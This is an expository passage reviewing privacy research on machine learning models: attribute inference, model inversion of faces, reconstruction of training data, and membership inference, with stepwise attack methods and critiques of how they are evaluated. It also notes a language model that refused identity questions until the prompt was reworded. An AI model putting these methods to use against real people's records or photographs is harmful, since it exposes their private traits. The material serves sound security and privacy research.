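For the VKORC1 attack this is about three points. They considered comparing the attack with the best possible guess made without the model, but decided against it because that would also count general trends as leakage. Fredrikson's 2014 study had compared the attack with guessing, which gave the headline figure of 22 points.

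They also worked out when the advantage should be large. Suppose that a gene has two equally common variants, and that the formula's predictions for them differ by an amount τ. The attacker chooses the variant whose predicted dose is closer to the patient's real dose. If the formula's errors follow a bell curve with spread σ, the attacker is right with probability

Φ(τ / 2σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations above its mean. An overfitted formula has a smaller σ for its training patients than for others. The table assumes spreads of 5 mg and 10 mg.

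| Difference the variant makes to the dose | Correct, training patients | Correct, other patients | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mg | 54% | 52% | 2 points |
| 10 mg | 84% | 69% | 15 points |
| 60 mg | 100% | 99.9% | 0.1 points |

The advantage is close to zero when the variant hardly affects the dose, because the attacker learns almost nothing about anyone. It is also close to zero when the variant affects the dose very strongly, because the attacker is right about nearly everyone. The measure is meant to work this way, but a low score does not show that Maria's genotype is safe, only that leaving her out of the training data would not make it safer.

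An attacker can also raise the score by deliberately guessing badly about people who seem to be non-members. Yeom and colleagues accept this oddity because an attacker who can do it must be able to tell members from non-members, which is itself a leak. They prove more generally that any attack with an attribute advantage can serve as a membership test with the same advantage. The attacker runs the attack on someone whose trait is already known and calls that person a member if the guess is right.

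Conversely, an attacker can use a membership test to infer a trait. An attacker who doesn't know Maria's genotype can complete her record with each possible genotype, test each version for membership, and choose the most common genotype among those that pass. On the warfarin data, this had a higher advantage than the direct attack Fredrikson used in 2014. Neither method reliably revealed whether a Netflix subscriber had rated a particular film.

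In 2022 Shagufta Mehnaz and colleagues published an attack designed to improve the guesses. It runs the classifier with every possible value of the unknown trait and compares each output with the person's known label. If only one value produces the right label, the attacker chooses it. If they all do, the attacker chooses the value that gives the highest confidence. If none does, the attacker chooses the value that gives the lowest confidence, on the assumption that confidence in a wrong label should be lowest when the whole record is correct. Mehnaz and colleagues reported better results than the 2014 attack, but they did not separate what the classifier had revealed from what an attacker could have guessed without it.

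### What an attacker could guess without the model

Statisticians have filled gaps in survey data since the 1970s and have not traditionally considered this a privacy problem. If someone's race is missing from a form, statisticians estimate it from the person's other answers and from data on similar people. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, compared attacks against this practice. They trained a neural network on a set of complete records to predict the missing trait, and gave the attacker the same records plus access to the target model.

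The first test used US census data and a classifier that predicted whether a person earned more than $90,000. The attack by Mehnaz and colleagues guessed gender correctly 63% of the time, compared with 59% for imputation and 52% for always guessing the more common gender. It guessed race correctly only 6% of the time, compared with 82% for imputation and 78% for always guessing the most common race. The attack often chose rare races because it doesn't account for how common each race is.

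The best black-box attack, which multiplied the classifier's confidence by the probability from imputation, reached 64% on gender and 83% on race. Jayaraman and Evans regard these results as similar to imputation's and conclude that black-box access added no significant risk. That conclusion is fair for race, though the five-point gain over imputation on gender is larger than the three points at issue in the warfarin study.

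Like Carlini and colleagues, they thought average accuracy was a poor measure of harm, especially because people with a minority trait often have the most to lose. So for their main test, they took 10,000 patients from the training data of a network that predicted surgical procedures from Texas hospital records, and the attacker had to name the 100 most likely to be Hispanic. About 28% of patients were Hispanic, so random guessing would get about 28 right.

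For this task they designed a white-box attack that uses the activations of the network's neurons, the units that make up its layers.

1. Take some patients whose ethnicity the attacker knows, mark all of them as Hispanic, and run their records through the network.
2. Find the ten neurons whose values are most consistently higher for the patients who really are Hispanic than for those with a false mark.
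3. Mark each of the 10,000 target patients as Hispanic, run their records through the network, and average the values of these ten neurons, giving more weight to those with a stronger correlation.
4. Combine this average with the result of imputation, and name the 100 patients with the highest scores.

The table shows the share of the 100 named patients who were Hispanic. Both attacks in the table use a small decision tree to combine information from the network with imputation.

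| Complete records the attacker has | Imputation alone | With black-box access | With white-box access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

Access to the network helped an attacker with 50 records a lot, but it gave an attacker with 5,000 no measurable advantage, because a difference of two points is within the experiment's random variation. In another version of the white-box attack, which multiplied the two scores, an attacker with 500 patient records reached 62%, the same as imputation with 5,000.

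The gap at 50 records is a little misleading, since imputation was right only 24% of the time, while picking patients at random would have been right 28% of the time. A similar test on the census data, in which the attacker looked for Asian people, gives another reason for caution. With 500 records, imputation was right about 25% of the people it named, and the white-box attack about 85%, but with only 50 records imputation was right about 55%. More data should not make a sound method worse, so a neural network may have been a bad choice for imputation with such small samples. A simpler statistical method might have narrowed the gap.

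Real attackers may also have plenty of records from the wrong population. When the attacker's 5,000 records came only from the smallest Texas hospitals, where fewer patients are Hispanic, the share of imputation's guesses that were correct fell to 44%. The white-box attack without imputation was right 49% of the time.

These results partly support both sides. McSherry's side can point out that the network revealed facts about Texas hospital patients in general. Jayaraman and Evans checked this by looking for patients whom imputation had rated as unlikely to be Hispanic but to whom the white-box attack gave a very high score. An average run had about 76 such patients, of whom about 39 were Hispanic. When they deleted those 39 from the training data and trained a new network, about 23 were still exposed, and about 11 others became exposed for the first time. Refusing to take part would therefore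 not have protected most of the 39.

But the attacker learned those general facts from the network, and this is where Cormode's argument is strongest. Calling an inference "science" suggests that the underlying knowledge is public, as the link between VKORC1 and warfarin is, but the statistical profile of a hospital's patients often isn't. If outsiders could not have learned that profile another way, releasing the model exposes the patients and similar people who have never been to that hospital. The release adds little when outsiders have good data of their own.

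Jayaraman and Evans take roughly this position. They say the source of an inference makes no difference to the person it harms, but researchers must identify the source because the remedies differ. If a model leaks facts about its training records, people can protect themselves by withholding their data. If it leaks facts about a population, the only remedies are to limit access to the model or what it discloses.

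By that standard, the warfarin formula leaked a little about its training patients and a lot about warfarin patients in general. How much new harm came from the general leak depends on what an insurer could already find in the medical literature, which the study did not measure.

### Why differential privacy did not help

Jayaraman and Evans retrained both networks with differential privacy at ε = 1, a fairly strict setting. On the Texas data, the white-box attack's precision changed by no more than random variation would explain, while the network's accuracy on new patients fell from 46% to 30%. On the census data, the classifier kept its accuracy of 86%, and the attack became slightly more precise. The ten chosen neurons' average correlation with being Asian rose from 0.29 to 0.38. The noise added for privacy had apparently concentrated the information about race in fewer neurons.

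None of this violates the guarantee of differential privacy, which limits only the effect of any one record. About 14,000 of the 50,000 patients in the Texas training data were Hispanic, and the network would learn much the same pattern if any one of them were missing. When the network was trained with differential privacy, the white-box attack was correct for 49% of the training patients it identified as Hispanic and 48% of those it identified from outside the training data. That is an advantage of one point by Yeom's measure, but 22 points when the attack is compared with imputation with 50 records.

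This seems to contradict the warfarin study, where ε = 1 did stop the attack. The difference is probably due to the size of the datasets. With 2,644 patients, the noise needed to mask one person also obscured the link between gene and dose. This protected people's genotypes, but only by making the formula less accurate, which is also why the simulated patients did badly. A hospital with far more patients could publish an accurate formula with the same ε, and the insurer could then use it to guess genotypes.

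### Traits outside the model's task

The warfarin formula had genotype among its inputs, and the Texas network had ethnicity. A model can still learn to recognize sensitive traits when its developer leaves them out, as Congzheng Song and Vitaly Shmatikov showed in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (2020). They call it "overlearning" when a model trained for one simple task also learns to recognize traits that the task does not call for. A classifier they trained only to tell men from women in photographs also learned features that distinguish people's races, including races absent from its training data, and features that identify individuals.

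This matters when an outsider can see a network's intermediate results. Developers have proposed protecting privacy by having a phone run the first layers of a network on a photograph and send only the resulting numbers to a company's server, which runs the remaining layers. But the company can collect other photographs of people whose race it knows, run them through the same first layers, and train a second classifier to predict race from the numbers. It can then apply that classifier to the numbers from Maria's phone.

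Song and Shmatikov also found that someone with little data could adapt such a model to a new task, like recognizing individuals, without access to the original training data. Training the network to hide the unwanted trait in its intermediate results did not prevent leakage for some tasks, because the features needed for those tasks also reveal the trait.

Overlearning exposes the person whose photograph goes into the model, even if that person isn't in the training data. McSherry's objection is weaker here. The general pattern that connects the numbers to race may count as science, but the company can't apply it to Maria until her phone sends the numbers, and she could keep her race from the company by not using the service. She may not know she has this choice, because the service asked only for a man-or-woman label and promised that her photograph would stay on her phone.

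## Can a face or a training image be rebuilt from a classifier?

Suppose Maria's employer uses a face recognition system trained on 40 people, including her, and an outsider knows her name but has never seen her. In 2015 Fredrikson and colleagues showed that the outsider could use such a system to produce a recognizable picture of her. The method they had used on the warfarin formula could not do this, because it tried every possible value of the unknown trait, and the roughly 10,300 pixels in each photograph they used have too many possible combinations to try.

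### Adjusting a blank image

The 2015 attack searches for an image that the classifier confidently labels as Maria.

1. Start with an image in which every pixel is zero.
2. Compute the classifier's confidence that the image shows Maria.
3. Work out for each pixel whether making it slightly brighter would raise or lower that confidence, and change all the pixels a little in the direction that raises it.
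4. Repeat up to 5,000 times, or stop early if 100 steps bring no improvement.

Fredrikson and colleagues tested this on a database of 40 people, with ten black-and-white photographs of each. They trained three classifiers on seven photographs per person. The simplest was softmax regression, which gives every pixel a weight for each person and adds up the results. Rebuilding a face from it took 1.4 seconds on average. The other two classifiers were small neural networks, and rebuilding a face from them took about 12 and 22 minutes.

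Fredrikson and colleagues paid workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks, to test whether the pictures were recognizable. Each worker saw a reconstruction beside five photographs from the database and had to pick the matching person or answer that nobody matched. For softmax regression, 75% of the answers were right, and when the person was among the five, workers picked them up to 87% of the time. Guessing among the six options would be right about 17% of the time. The researchers also report nearly 95% for "skilled" workers, but this result is inflated because they defined skilled workers by success at the same task, as those who had completed at least five of the tasks with at least 75% accuracy.

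Step 3 is easy with white-box access. With only black-box access, the attacker has to estimate each pixel's effect by querying the classifier, which takes about 20,000 queries per step. The black-box attack still worked on softmax regression in about a minute, but the researchers estimated that reconstructing one face from either neural network would take 50 to 80 days.

### A likeness of a class

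The picture is a blend of Maria's seven training photographs, not a copy of any one of them, and it looks like her because all seven show her. In softmax regression, the weights for Maria are high where her photographs tend to be brighter than other people's, and the attack roughly reproduces that pattern as an image.

When a class contains many different things, the blend doesn't look like any of them. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) tried a similar search on a network that sorted small photographs into animals and vehicles, and got blurry, noisy images that represented a class as a whole.

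A reconstructed face exposes someone even though no photograph leaks. The outsider has learned something private by McSherry's test, because the system would have had no class for Maria if she had withheld all her photographs. Withholding only one of the seven would hardly have helped.

### Answers from a survey

In the same paper, Fredrikson and colleagues used attribute inference on two decision trees that others had published on BigML. One tree was trained on a survey about how Americans like their steak, which also asked whether people had ever cheated on their partner. Of the 332 respondents in the test, about 57 said yes.

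The black-box attack, adapted from the warfarin study, identified about 14 people as cheaters, 12 of them correctly. The white-box attack also used the number of training records that had followed each branch of the tree. It identified about 12 people, all correctly.

The second tree came from a much larger survey, and the sensitive question was whether people had watched a pornographic film in the past year. Here the black-box attack was right about only 39% of the people it named. The white-box attack again made no false accusations, but it found only 0.7% of those who had said yes. (The paper's figures for this survey don't quite add up. It gives the white-box attack a lower overall accuracy than always answering "no", which is impossible for an attack with no false positives.)

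When the researchers trained new trees on half the respondents, precision was up to 70 percentage points higher for people in that half than for the others. The corresponding gap in the warfarin study was three percentage points of accuracy, so these trees leaked far more about their training records.

### Searching among realistic faces

The face attack worked less well on more accurate classifiers. It recovered sharp, recognizable features from softmax regression, which had an error rate of 7.5%, but only a blur from the network with the lowest error rate, 3.3%. On modern deep networks, the method usually fails altogether.

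This is because most arrangements of pixels look like static, and the classifier was trained only on faces, not static. The search therefore tends to end at a meaningless image that the network labels as Maria. In *SoK: Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the 2015 method to make images that resemble random noise but receive a confidence above 0.9. The search can also get stuck because a deep network's confidence rises and falls unevenly as the pixels change.

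In *The Secret Revealer*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) solved much of this by restricting the search to realistic faces. They first trained a generative adversarial network on public photographs. Its generator turns a short list of random numbers into an image, and its discriminator classifies images as generated or real. The two are trained against each other, and the generator learns to make convincing faces. The public photographs need not include Maria, and in the experiments they included nobody the target classifier could recognize.

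The attacker then adjusts the list of numbers, z, instead of the pixels. The goal is to minimize

loss = −ln P(Maria | G(z)) + λ × (penalty for an unrealistic image)

where G(z) is the image that the generator makes from z, and P is the target classifier's confidence that it shows Maria. The first term is 4.6 when the confidence is 0.01 and 0.1 when it is 0.9. The penalty comes from the discriminator and is higher for images that look fake. The number λ sets how much realism counts, and Zhang's team effectively used 0.01. They ran the search from five random starting points, with 1,500 steps each, and kept the image with the lowest first term. The survey *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (2024) gives this two-part loss as the typical form for attacks that use a generator.

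Zhang and colleagues attacked an advanced face recognition network and reported identification accuracy about 75% better than with the older method. They also proved that, by their measure, a classifier becomes more vulnerable to inversion as it gets better at predicting the label from the sensitive features. This is compatible with the finding by Yeom and colleagues that overfitting increases leakage, because Yeom's team measured leakage about particular training records. Inversion instead recovers what a class has in common, which a good classifier has to learn.

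Later attacks improved the search. The attack in *A Closer Look at GAN Priors* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the numbers passed between the generator's layers as well as its input, within a limit that keeps the image realistic. Another attack, PLGMI, uses the target classifier to label each public photograph with whichever of the classifier's classes it most resembles, then trains the generator to produce faces for a chosen class. Several of these attacks have reported success rates above 90%.

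### Who decides whether a face matches?

Those rates depend on a scoring method that Zhang's team introduced. Researchers train a second classifier on the same private photographs as the target, and they count the attack as a success if the second classifier also labels the reconstruction as Maria.

Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, argue that this method counts many failures as successes. Researchers have long known that people can construct images that look nothing like a class but still get its label. An inversion attack searches for high confidence, so it can produce such images by accident. Other classifiers trained on the same data for the same task, including the scoring classifier, often mislabel these images too.

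To test this, Ho and colleagues attacked a network trained on photographs of 530 people and picked out the reconstructions that did not resemble their targets. The scoring classifier classified 89% of these as the target, compared with 0.9% of an equal number of ordinary photographs of unrelated people, each paired with a random target. With a different attack and dataset, the figures were 98% and zero.

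The comparison makes the scoring classifier look somewhat less reliable than it is. An attack pushes its images towards the target, so even a failed reconstruction may have the right jaw or hairline, which a random stranger usually won't. Some of the 89% may therefore contain information about the person, though not enough for a viewer to recognize them. But the gap is so wide that a match from the scoring classifier is clearly poor evidence of a likeness.

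Ho and colleagues then rescored the attacks with Gemini 2.0, a language model that accepts images. They gave it each reconstruction alongside four real photographs of the target and asked whether the images showed the same person. The table gives some of the results.

| Attack | Private photographs | Generator's training images | Success by scoring classifier | Success by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
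| PPA | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 91% | 28% |
| IF-GMI (Qiu's attack) | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 96% | 34% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | MetFaces | 73% | 2% |
| PLGMI | CelebA | CelebA, other people | 99% | 74% |
| PLGMI | CelebA | FFHQ | 89% | 48% |
| KEDMI | CelebA | CelebA, other people | 73% | 70% |
| KEDMI | CelebA | FFHQ | 42% | 38% |

The 27 setups tested included four with defenses and one with dog breeds instead of faces. No attack reached an 80% success rate when measured with Gemini.

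For KEDMI, the two methods give similar totals but count different images as successes. With the CelebA generator, the scoring classifier accepted 75% of the images that Gemini accepted and 70% of those that Gemini rejected, so its decisions were almost unrelated to Gemini's. If Gemini is right, the old method also ranked some models in the wrong order. It rated one network 12 points safer than another, while Gemini rated it two points less safe.

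Gemini makes mistakes too. On real photographs from FaceScrub, it recognized the same person 94% of the time and wrongly matched different people 4% of the time. Reconstructions are harder to judge, so Ho and colleagues had four people assess each of 300 and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95% of the images that people had accepted, but also 23% of those they had rejected. Dropping the 85 disputed images probably made Gemini look more accurate than it is.

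This error could greatly inflate the low scores. If Gemini wrongly accepted 23% of failures in the PPA test, where it accepted 28% of all images, only about 8% of the images truly resembled their targets. The error rate must vary between setups, though, because Gemini accepted only 2% of all the images made with MetFaces. Ho and colleagues also report a lower overall false positive rate for Gemini, 15%, when human judgments are the standard. By that standard, the scoring classifier's rate is 44%, which is well below most of the rates they found for it when Gemini's judgments were the standard.

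Other choices had smaller effects. Three wordings of the question averaged 29%, with a spread of about three points, and the newer Gemini 2.5 performed almost the same as Gemini 2.0. Ho and colleagues could not use their original prompt with ChatGPT-5, which refused about four-fifths of the questions, but it rarely refused once they removed the wording about identity. CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, so a language model may already recognize some of the faces and may be less accurate with private individuals.

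A reconstructed image might also help an attacker even if no person could recognize Maria in it. A stalker needs a recognizable likeness, but someone with a large photograph collection could use software to search it for the closest match. Neither scoring method measures how much an image would help with that search, since the scoring classifier was trained on photographs that the attacker is supposed to lack.

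The corrected figures are still worryingly high. When the generator had trained on similar photographs, several attacks produced faces that Gemini matched to the target about 70% to 80% of the time. The BREP-MI attack, which uses only the label the classifier returns and no confidence values, reached 73%. In 2015, Fredrikson and colleagues thought that recovering a face from labels alone seemed impossible.

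### How much of the face comes from the generator?

A generator can make a convincing face without the target classifier, so a sharp picture alone is not evidence of a leak. The generator supplies the features all faces share and fills in details that don't affect the classifier's output, perhaps the background or skin texture. The classifier only guides the search among the faces the generator can make.

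Ho's results show how much the generator matters. With PLGMI, replacing the CelebA generator with one trained on FFHQ, a set of 70,000 photographs from Flickr, lowered the success rate, as judged by Gemini, from 74% to 48% against the same target classifier. The CelebA generator probably did better because its training photographs came from the same source as the private ones. The amount of data doesn't explain the drop, since FFHQ is the larger collection. With a generator trained on MetFaces, a set of 1,336 faces from works of art, the success rate on FaceScrub fell to 2%. Gemini mistakes photographs of different people for the same person more often than that, so there may have been no real successes.

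But the generator had not been trained on images of the target people. Without guidance from the classifier, few of its faces should have matched them, so the classifier must have supplied most of what distinguished one person from another. Wen and colleagues likewise found that quality dropped only moderately when they gave the attacks different public images, and concluded that the attacks do more than fill in plausible data.

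They also trained a classifier on photographs, some of which had a black square added to the bottom right corner as a marker, then ran several attacks on it. Zhang's attack clearly reproduced the square. Unless the generator had learned such squares from its own training photographs, this detail came from the classifier. An older attack, which learns to turn a classifier's confidence vectors back into images, never reproduced the square, even when the researchers gave it sample photographs that contained one.

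A fairer measure would compare the attack with the best guess an attacker could make without the model, as Jayaraman and Evans did for missing traits. For faces, the baseline could be a generator given only Maria's age, sex and ethnicity. Ho's figures have no such baseline, so they don't show how much of the resemblance goes beyond those broad traits.

### Recovering actual training images

None of these attacks tries to recover a particular photograph. Haim and colleagues did, using only the parameters of a trained network. Their method relies on a mathematical result about certain simple networks that learn to separate two classes. If training continues long enough after the network has classified every example correctly, its parameters approach a weighted sum over the training examples:

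parameters ≈ Σ (weight of example i) × (label of example i) × (gradient at example i)

The label is +1 or −1, and the gradient describes how the network's output on that example would change if each parameter changed slightly. The weights are zero except for examples "on the margin", the ones the network separates least decisively.

The attacker, who knows the parameters but not the examples, starts with random images and weights, computes the sum, and adjusts the images and weights until the sum matches the real parameters. In the main experiment, the network had about 4.1 million parameters and the 500 training images contained about 1.5 million numbers, so there were more equations than unknowns. This suggests that the parameters hold enough information to determine the images. Haim and colleagues say they don't fully understand why the search finds real training images, since other solutions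 might exist.

The attack recovered dozens of training images, slightly noisy but plainly recognizable. One network sorted CIFAR-10 photographs into animals and vehicles, and the other sorted handwritten digits into odd and even. The networks were 78% and 88% accurate on new images, so they had learned patterns that generalized as well as memorizing training images.

The conditions strongly favored the attack. Each network trained on all 500 images at once for a million rounds, and its first layer started with unusually small parameters, which made the reconstructions much better. Only images on the margin were recoverable, and larger training sets made the attack harder. The researchers ran the search 100 times to produce 100,000 candidate images, then found the best ones by comparing them with the real training set. An attacker wouldn't have that set and would have to pick out the true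 images from a much larger number of failures.

*Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) relaxed some of these conditions. It extended the attack to more than two classes and to training sets of 5,000 images. It also replaced the small starting parameters with weight decay, a standard technique that keeps parameters small. Like the work by Haim's team, it left convolutional networks, the usual design for images, to future work.

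### An attacker who knows everyone but Maria

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, studied a much more powerful attacker, who has the model's parameters, knows how the developer trained it, and has every training record except one. They call this attacker unrealistic, but chose it because a model that withstands it also withstands weaker ones, and because differential privacy implicitly assumes the same attacker.

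This attacker needs only algebra against simple models. Suppose a hospital fits a linear formula for warfarin doses by least squares. Each patient's error is the predicted dose minus the real one. At the best fit, all the patients' errors add up to zero, and so do the errors multiplied by the patients' ages. If the errors of everyone except Maria add up to 4 mg, her error must be −4 mg. If everyone else's errors multiplied by their ages add up to 240, her error multiplied by her age must be −240, and dividing by −4 gives her age, 60. The same division gives every other field in her record, and her real dose is 4 mg above the prediction.

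The attack works equally well whether or not the formula overfits. It recovers the record exactly if the developer found the best fit and Maria's error isn't zero. Logistic regression has the same weakness.

Neural networks have no such formula, so Balle and colleagues trained another network to do the reconstruction. The attacker adds one known image to the records they already have, trains a shadow model on the result, and repeats this with thousands of different images. The reconstruction network learns to reconstruct the added image from a shadow model's parameters. The attacker then gives it the real model's parameters.

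A reconstruction counted as successful if it was closer to the missing image than any image the attacker already had. The table shows the average squared error per pixel over 1,000 targets.

| Condition | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Closest image the attacker already had | 0.023 | 0.029 |
| Attack under standard conditions | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| Attacker sees only the model's outputs | 0.011 | 0.020 |
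| Attacker doesn't know the starting parameters | 0.070 | 0.093 |

The networks were small and hardly overfitted. The digit classifier was over 94% accurate, with a gap of less than one point between training and test accuracy. But the CIFAR-10 classifier was only about 40% accurate, far below what a developer would deploy, and the attack needed about 10,000 shadow models to produce reconstructions closer to the target than the closest known image.

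The attack failed completely when the attacker did not know the model's starting parameters. Developers normally choose these at random, but an outsider may know them if the developer published the random seed or started from a public model and trained it further on private data. Many developers start from public models, so an attacker is more likely to know the starting parameters than to know all the other records.

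### Larger models and datasets

Wen and colleagues compared ten attacks on the same networks, with training sets of up to 20,000 images. Each attack had to output as many images as the training set contained, without using the real data to select them. None recovered a training set exactly.

Haim's attack was one of the ten. The images it reconstructed from VGG16, a convolutional network trained to recognize faces, scored at most 0.05 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Haim and colleagues had treated scores above 0.4 as good. VGG16 was a hard test, because they had already reported difficulty with convolutional networks.

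The three attacks that use a generator gave the best pictures, but these still resembled a class rather than particular training images. Wen and colleagues measured coverage, the share of training images that are the closest match for at least one reconstruction. For PLGMI, coverage fell from 100% with 1,000 training images to between 14% and 19% with 20,000, depending on how they measured similarity. The 100% means little, since the 2015 attack also reached it while producing static. With 1,000 people and 1,000 images, there was apparently one photograph per person, so any output for a person had only one image to match. With about 20 photographs per person, the outputs kept matching the same few.

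In another test, GPT-4o, a language model, picked which of six reconstructions, each from a network trained on a different number of images, looked most like a given training photograph. For each of the three attacks, it picked the reconstruction from the network with the smallest training set for 303 to 349 of 1,000 photographs, and the one from the network with the largest for 35 to 68. The average memorization score fell from 1.0 for the smallest training set to 0.3 for the largest. This fits the idea that attacks recover more individual detail from networks that memorize more, though the researchers had first used the real photographs to select the best candidate reconstructions.

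The pattern was less regular on Swin, a newer type of network, where GPT-4o most often chose the reconstruction from 2,000 training images. It chose that one 435 times, compared with 101 times for 1,000 images and four times for 20,000.

Starting from a pretrained network made a larger difference. Wen and colleagues compared reconstructions from a network trained only on the private photographs with those from a network trained on other data first and then on the same photographs. At every size, GPT-4o judged the pretrained network's reconstruction closer to the real photograph in at least 983 of 1,000 cases. The pretrained network was also more accurate on new photographs, which suggests it had learned more about faces in general as well as about these people.

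## How serious is the leakage outside the laboratory?

Researchers who test a membership attack usually draw half of the candidates from the target's training data. An insurer that ran the same attack on a hospital's classifier would find it harder, because most of the insurer's customers have never been patients there. The hospital's classifier would also have been built for use on new patients, whereas many laboratory targets are too inaccurate for anyone to use. Two studies from 2026 argue that the attacks largely fail once researchers correct for these differences. Their measurements are mostly convincing but don't fully support their claims about privacy.

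### When few candidates are members

Shokri and colleagues reported a precision of 97% for their attack on one image classifier. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, work out that this attack flagged 99% of members and 3.06% of non-members. If p is the share of members among the candidates, then

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

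where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. The table applies the formula to 10,000 candidates.

| Members among the candidates | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,950 | 153 | 97% |
| 10% | 990 | 275 | 78% |
| 1% | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 306 | 3% |

Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, raised this problem when researchers studying machine learning models assumed an even split between members and non-members. Their example is a hospital that trains a model on the patients it admitted during an epidemic, so the non-members are everyone else in the city. When they went from an even split to ten non-members per member on a set of shopping records, the best precision of the low-loss rule fell from 73% to 21%, and that of the shadow-model attack fell from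 73% to 33%.

They then designed an attack, Morgan, that works much better. It adds a little random noise to a record 100 times and counts how often the loss rises. Training tends to leave a member's record near a low point of the loss, where almost any change raises it. On the shopping records, Morgan flagged a record only if the loss rose in at least 88 of the 100 trials and the record's own loss lay within a narrow band. With ten non-members per member, 97.5% of the records it flagged were members.

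Morgan caught only about one member in a thousand in the evenly split test, and the classifier was badly overfitted, with 100% accuracy on its training data and 71% on new shoppers. Still, the result shows that an attacker can identify a few members with confidence even when members are a small share of the people tested.

The share of members also depends on what the attacker already knows. Suppose the insurer knows that Maria had pneumonia last winter and lives beside the hospital, and puts the chance that her scan is in the training data at 30%. If the attack in the table flags her, that chance rises to 93%. An insurer that tests 100,000 customers will get mostly false alarms, but one that already has reason to suspect a particular person's scan is in the data can trust a flag nearly as much as the laboratory attacker can.

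### Attacking a well-trained classifier

Jebreel also led the other 2026 study, *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, which reran the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) on better classifiers. It started with a CIFAR-10 classifier trained much as in the original tests of LiRA. This classifier was 99.9% accurate on its training images and 93.6% accurate on new ones. But it was so confident about its training images that its average loss was 71 times as high on new images, and LiRA exploits this difference in confidence.

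The researchers then trained classifiers with stronger measures against overfitting. They rotated the training images, changed their colors, and pasted patches of one image into another. They also switched off a random tenth of the network's units during training and penalized large parameters more heavily. In another version, they took a network already trained on ImageNet and trained it on CIFAR-10 for only five passes.

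| CIFAR-10 classifier | Accuracy on new images | Loss on new images divided by loss on training images | Members caught at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained as in the original tests | 93.6% | 71 | 10.3% |
| With measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% |
| With those measures and pretraining | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% |

The safer classifiers were also more accurate, so even a developer who didn't care about privacy would have good reason to prefer them. The newer network design probably accounts for some of the rise in accuracy in the last row, but a pretrained network of the original design resisted the attack about as well. On CIFAR-100, the share of members caught fell from 15.8% to 3.1% and then 2.4%. A classifier of German traffic signs leaked almost nothing even without special measures, and LiRA caught 0.3% of its members.

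These figures slightly understate leakage from the better classifiers, because they all come from one version of LiRA. Another version assumes the same spread for every image's bell curves instead of estimating each one separately. It identified 3.5% of members on the CIFAR-10 classifiers with measures against overfitting, and 0.8% after pretraining. A sensible attacker would switch to it. Leakage would then have fallen twelvefold instead of twentyfold, which is still a large drop.

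The study also removed an advantage that earlier tests had given the attacker. Researchers had usually set the score above which the attack flags a record by looking at the target's scores for known members and non-members. A real attacker has no such list and must set the cut-off using shadow models. When the attacker did this and aimed for one false alarm per 100,000 non-members, precision against the classifier with measures against overfitting averaged 91% if one candidate in ten was a member, and 67% if one in a hundred was. When the aim was one false alarm per 1,000, precision averaged 73% and 22% respectively.

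Precision at the strict setting varied widely between targets, because a cut-off that suits the shadow models may not suit the target. The actual false-positive rate averaged about 33 times what the attacker had aimed for. The attack identified only 0.2% of members, or about 56 of 25,000 images. The version with a shared spread again did better, identifying 0.6% of members with a precision of 97% at one in ten and 80% at one in a hundred.

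### Does the attack find the same records twice?

The same study repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times, changing only the random choices made in training. Each run used 256 classifiers, and an image was flagged if the attack caught it in at least one of them. At the strict setting, the 12 runs flagged 4,833 different images, but only 367 (7.6%) were flagged in every run. At the looser setting, 2,748 of 18,132 images (15.2%) were flagged in every run. Any two runs agreed on about half of the images that either had flagged.

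Because retraining a model can change which patients are most exposed, a hospital can't rely on one test to find and protect them. But an attacker faces one particular model, and a patient exposed by that model is still at risk even if a retrained version would have exposed someone else. The study itself says that the instability does not mean a model already in use is free of risk.

Some of the disagreement may also come from measuring with too few models. When the researchers ranked images by their typical scores instead of applying a cut-off, two runs agreed on an average of 4,157 of the 5,000 most exposed images. Carlini and colleagues compared two sets of 100,000 networks and found that they agreed on 4,974 of 5,000. The comparison is rough because the two teams trained their networks differently and used different scores, but it suggests that some images really are more exposed than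 others for a fixed dataset and training method, and that identifying them takes a great many models.

### Sixty-one tests against a checklist

In their critical review, Jebreel and colleagues asked whether the best-known attacks had ever worked under realistic conditions. They covered 61 attack-dataset pairs from other researchers' tests of 13 black-box attacks on neural network classifiers. The table gives four of their conditions.

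| Condition | Requirement | How many met it |
|---|---|---|
| Target not overfitted | At most 10 points more accurate on training data than on new data | 10 of the 37 pairs with enough information |
| Target good enough to use | Accuracy within 5% of the best known | 12 of the 50 pairs with enough information |
| Attack reliable | Almost no false positives, and at least 95% precision when one candidate in ten is a member | 16 of 61 pairs |
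| Attack affordable | At most one extra model, and no other heavy computation | 5 of 13 attacks |

No pair met all four criteria. Two met three, both on handwritten digits. One was Long and colleagues' attack on records with few neighbors, which needed 50 extra models and, by the review's count, identified only one digit. The other needed one extra model but was unreliable, with a precision of 66% on an even split of members and nonmembers.

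The review fairly criticizes the field for testing attacks on unrealistic targets. Some of the most quoted results come from models like the CIFAR-100 classifier in the base-rate example, which classified about 20% of new images correctly, compared with about 96% for the best known classifier. Researchers also tend to hold back half of their data for shadow models, so the target has less training data and overfits more than a real product would.

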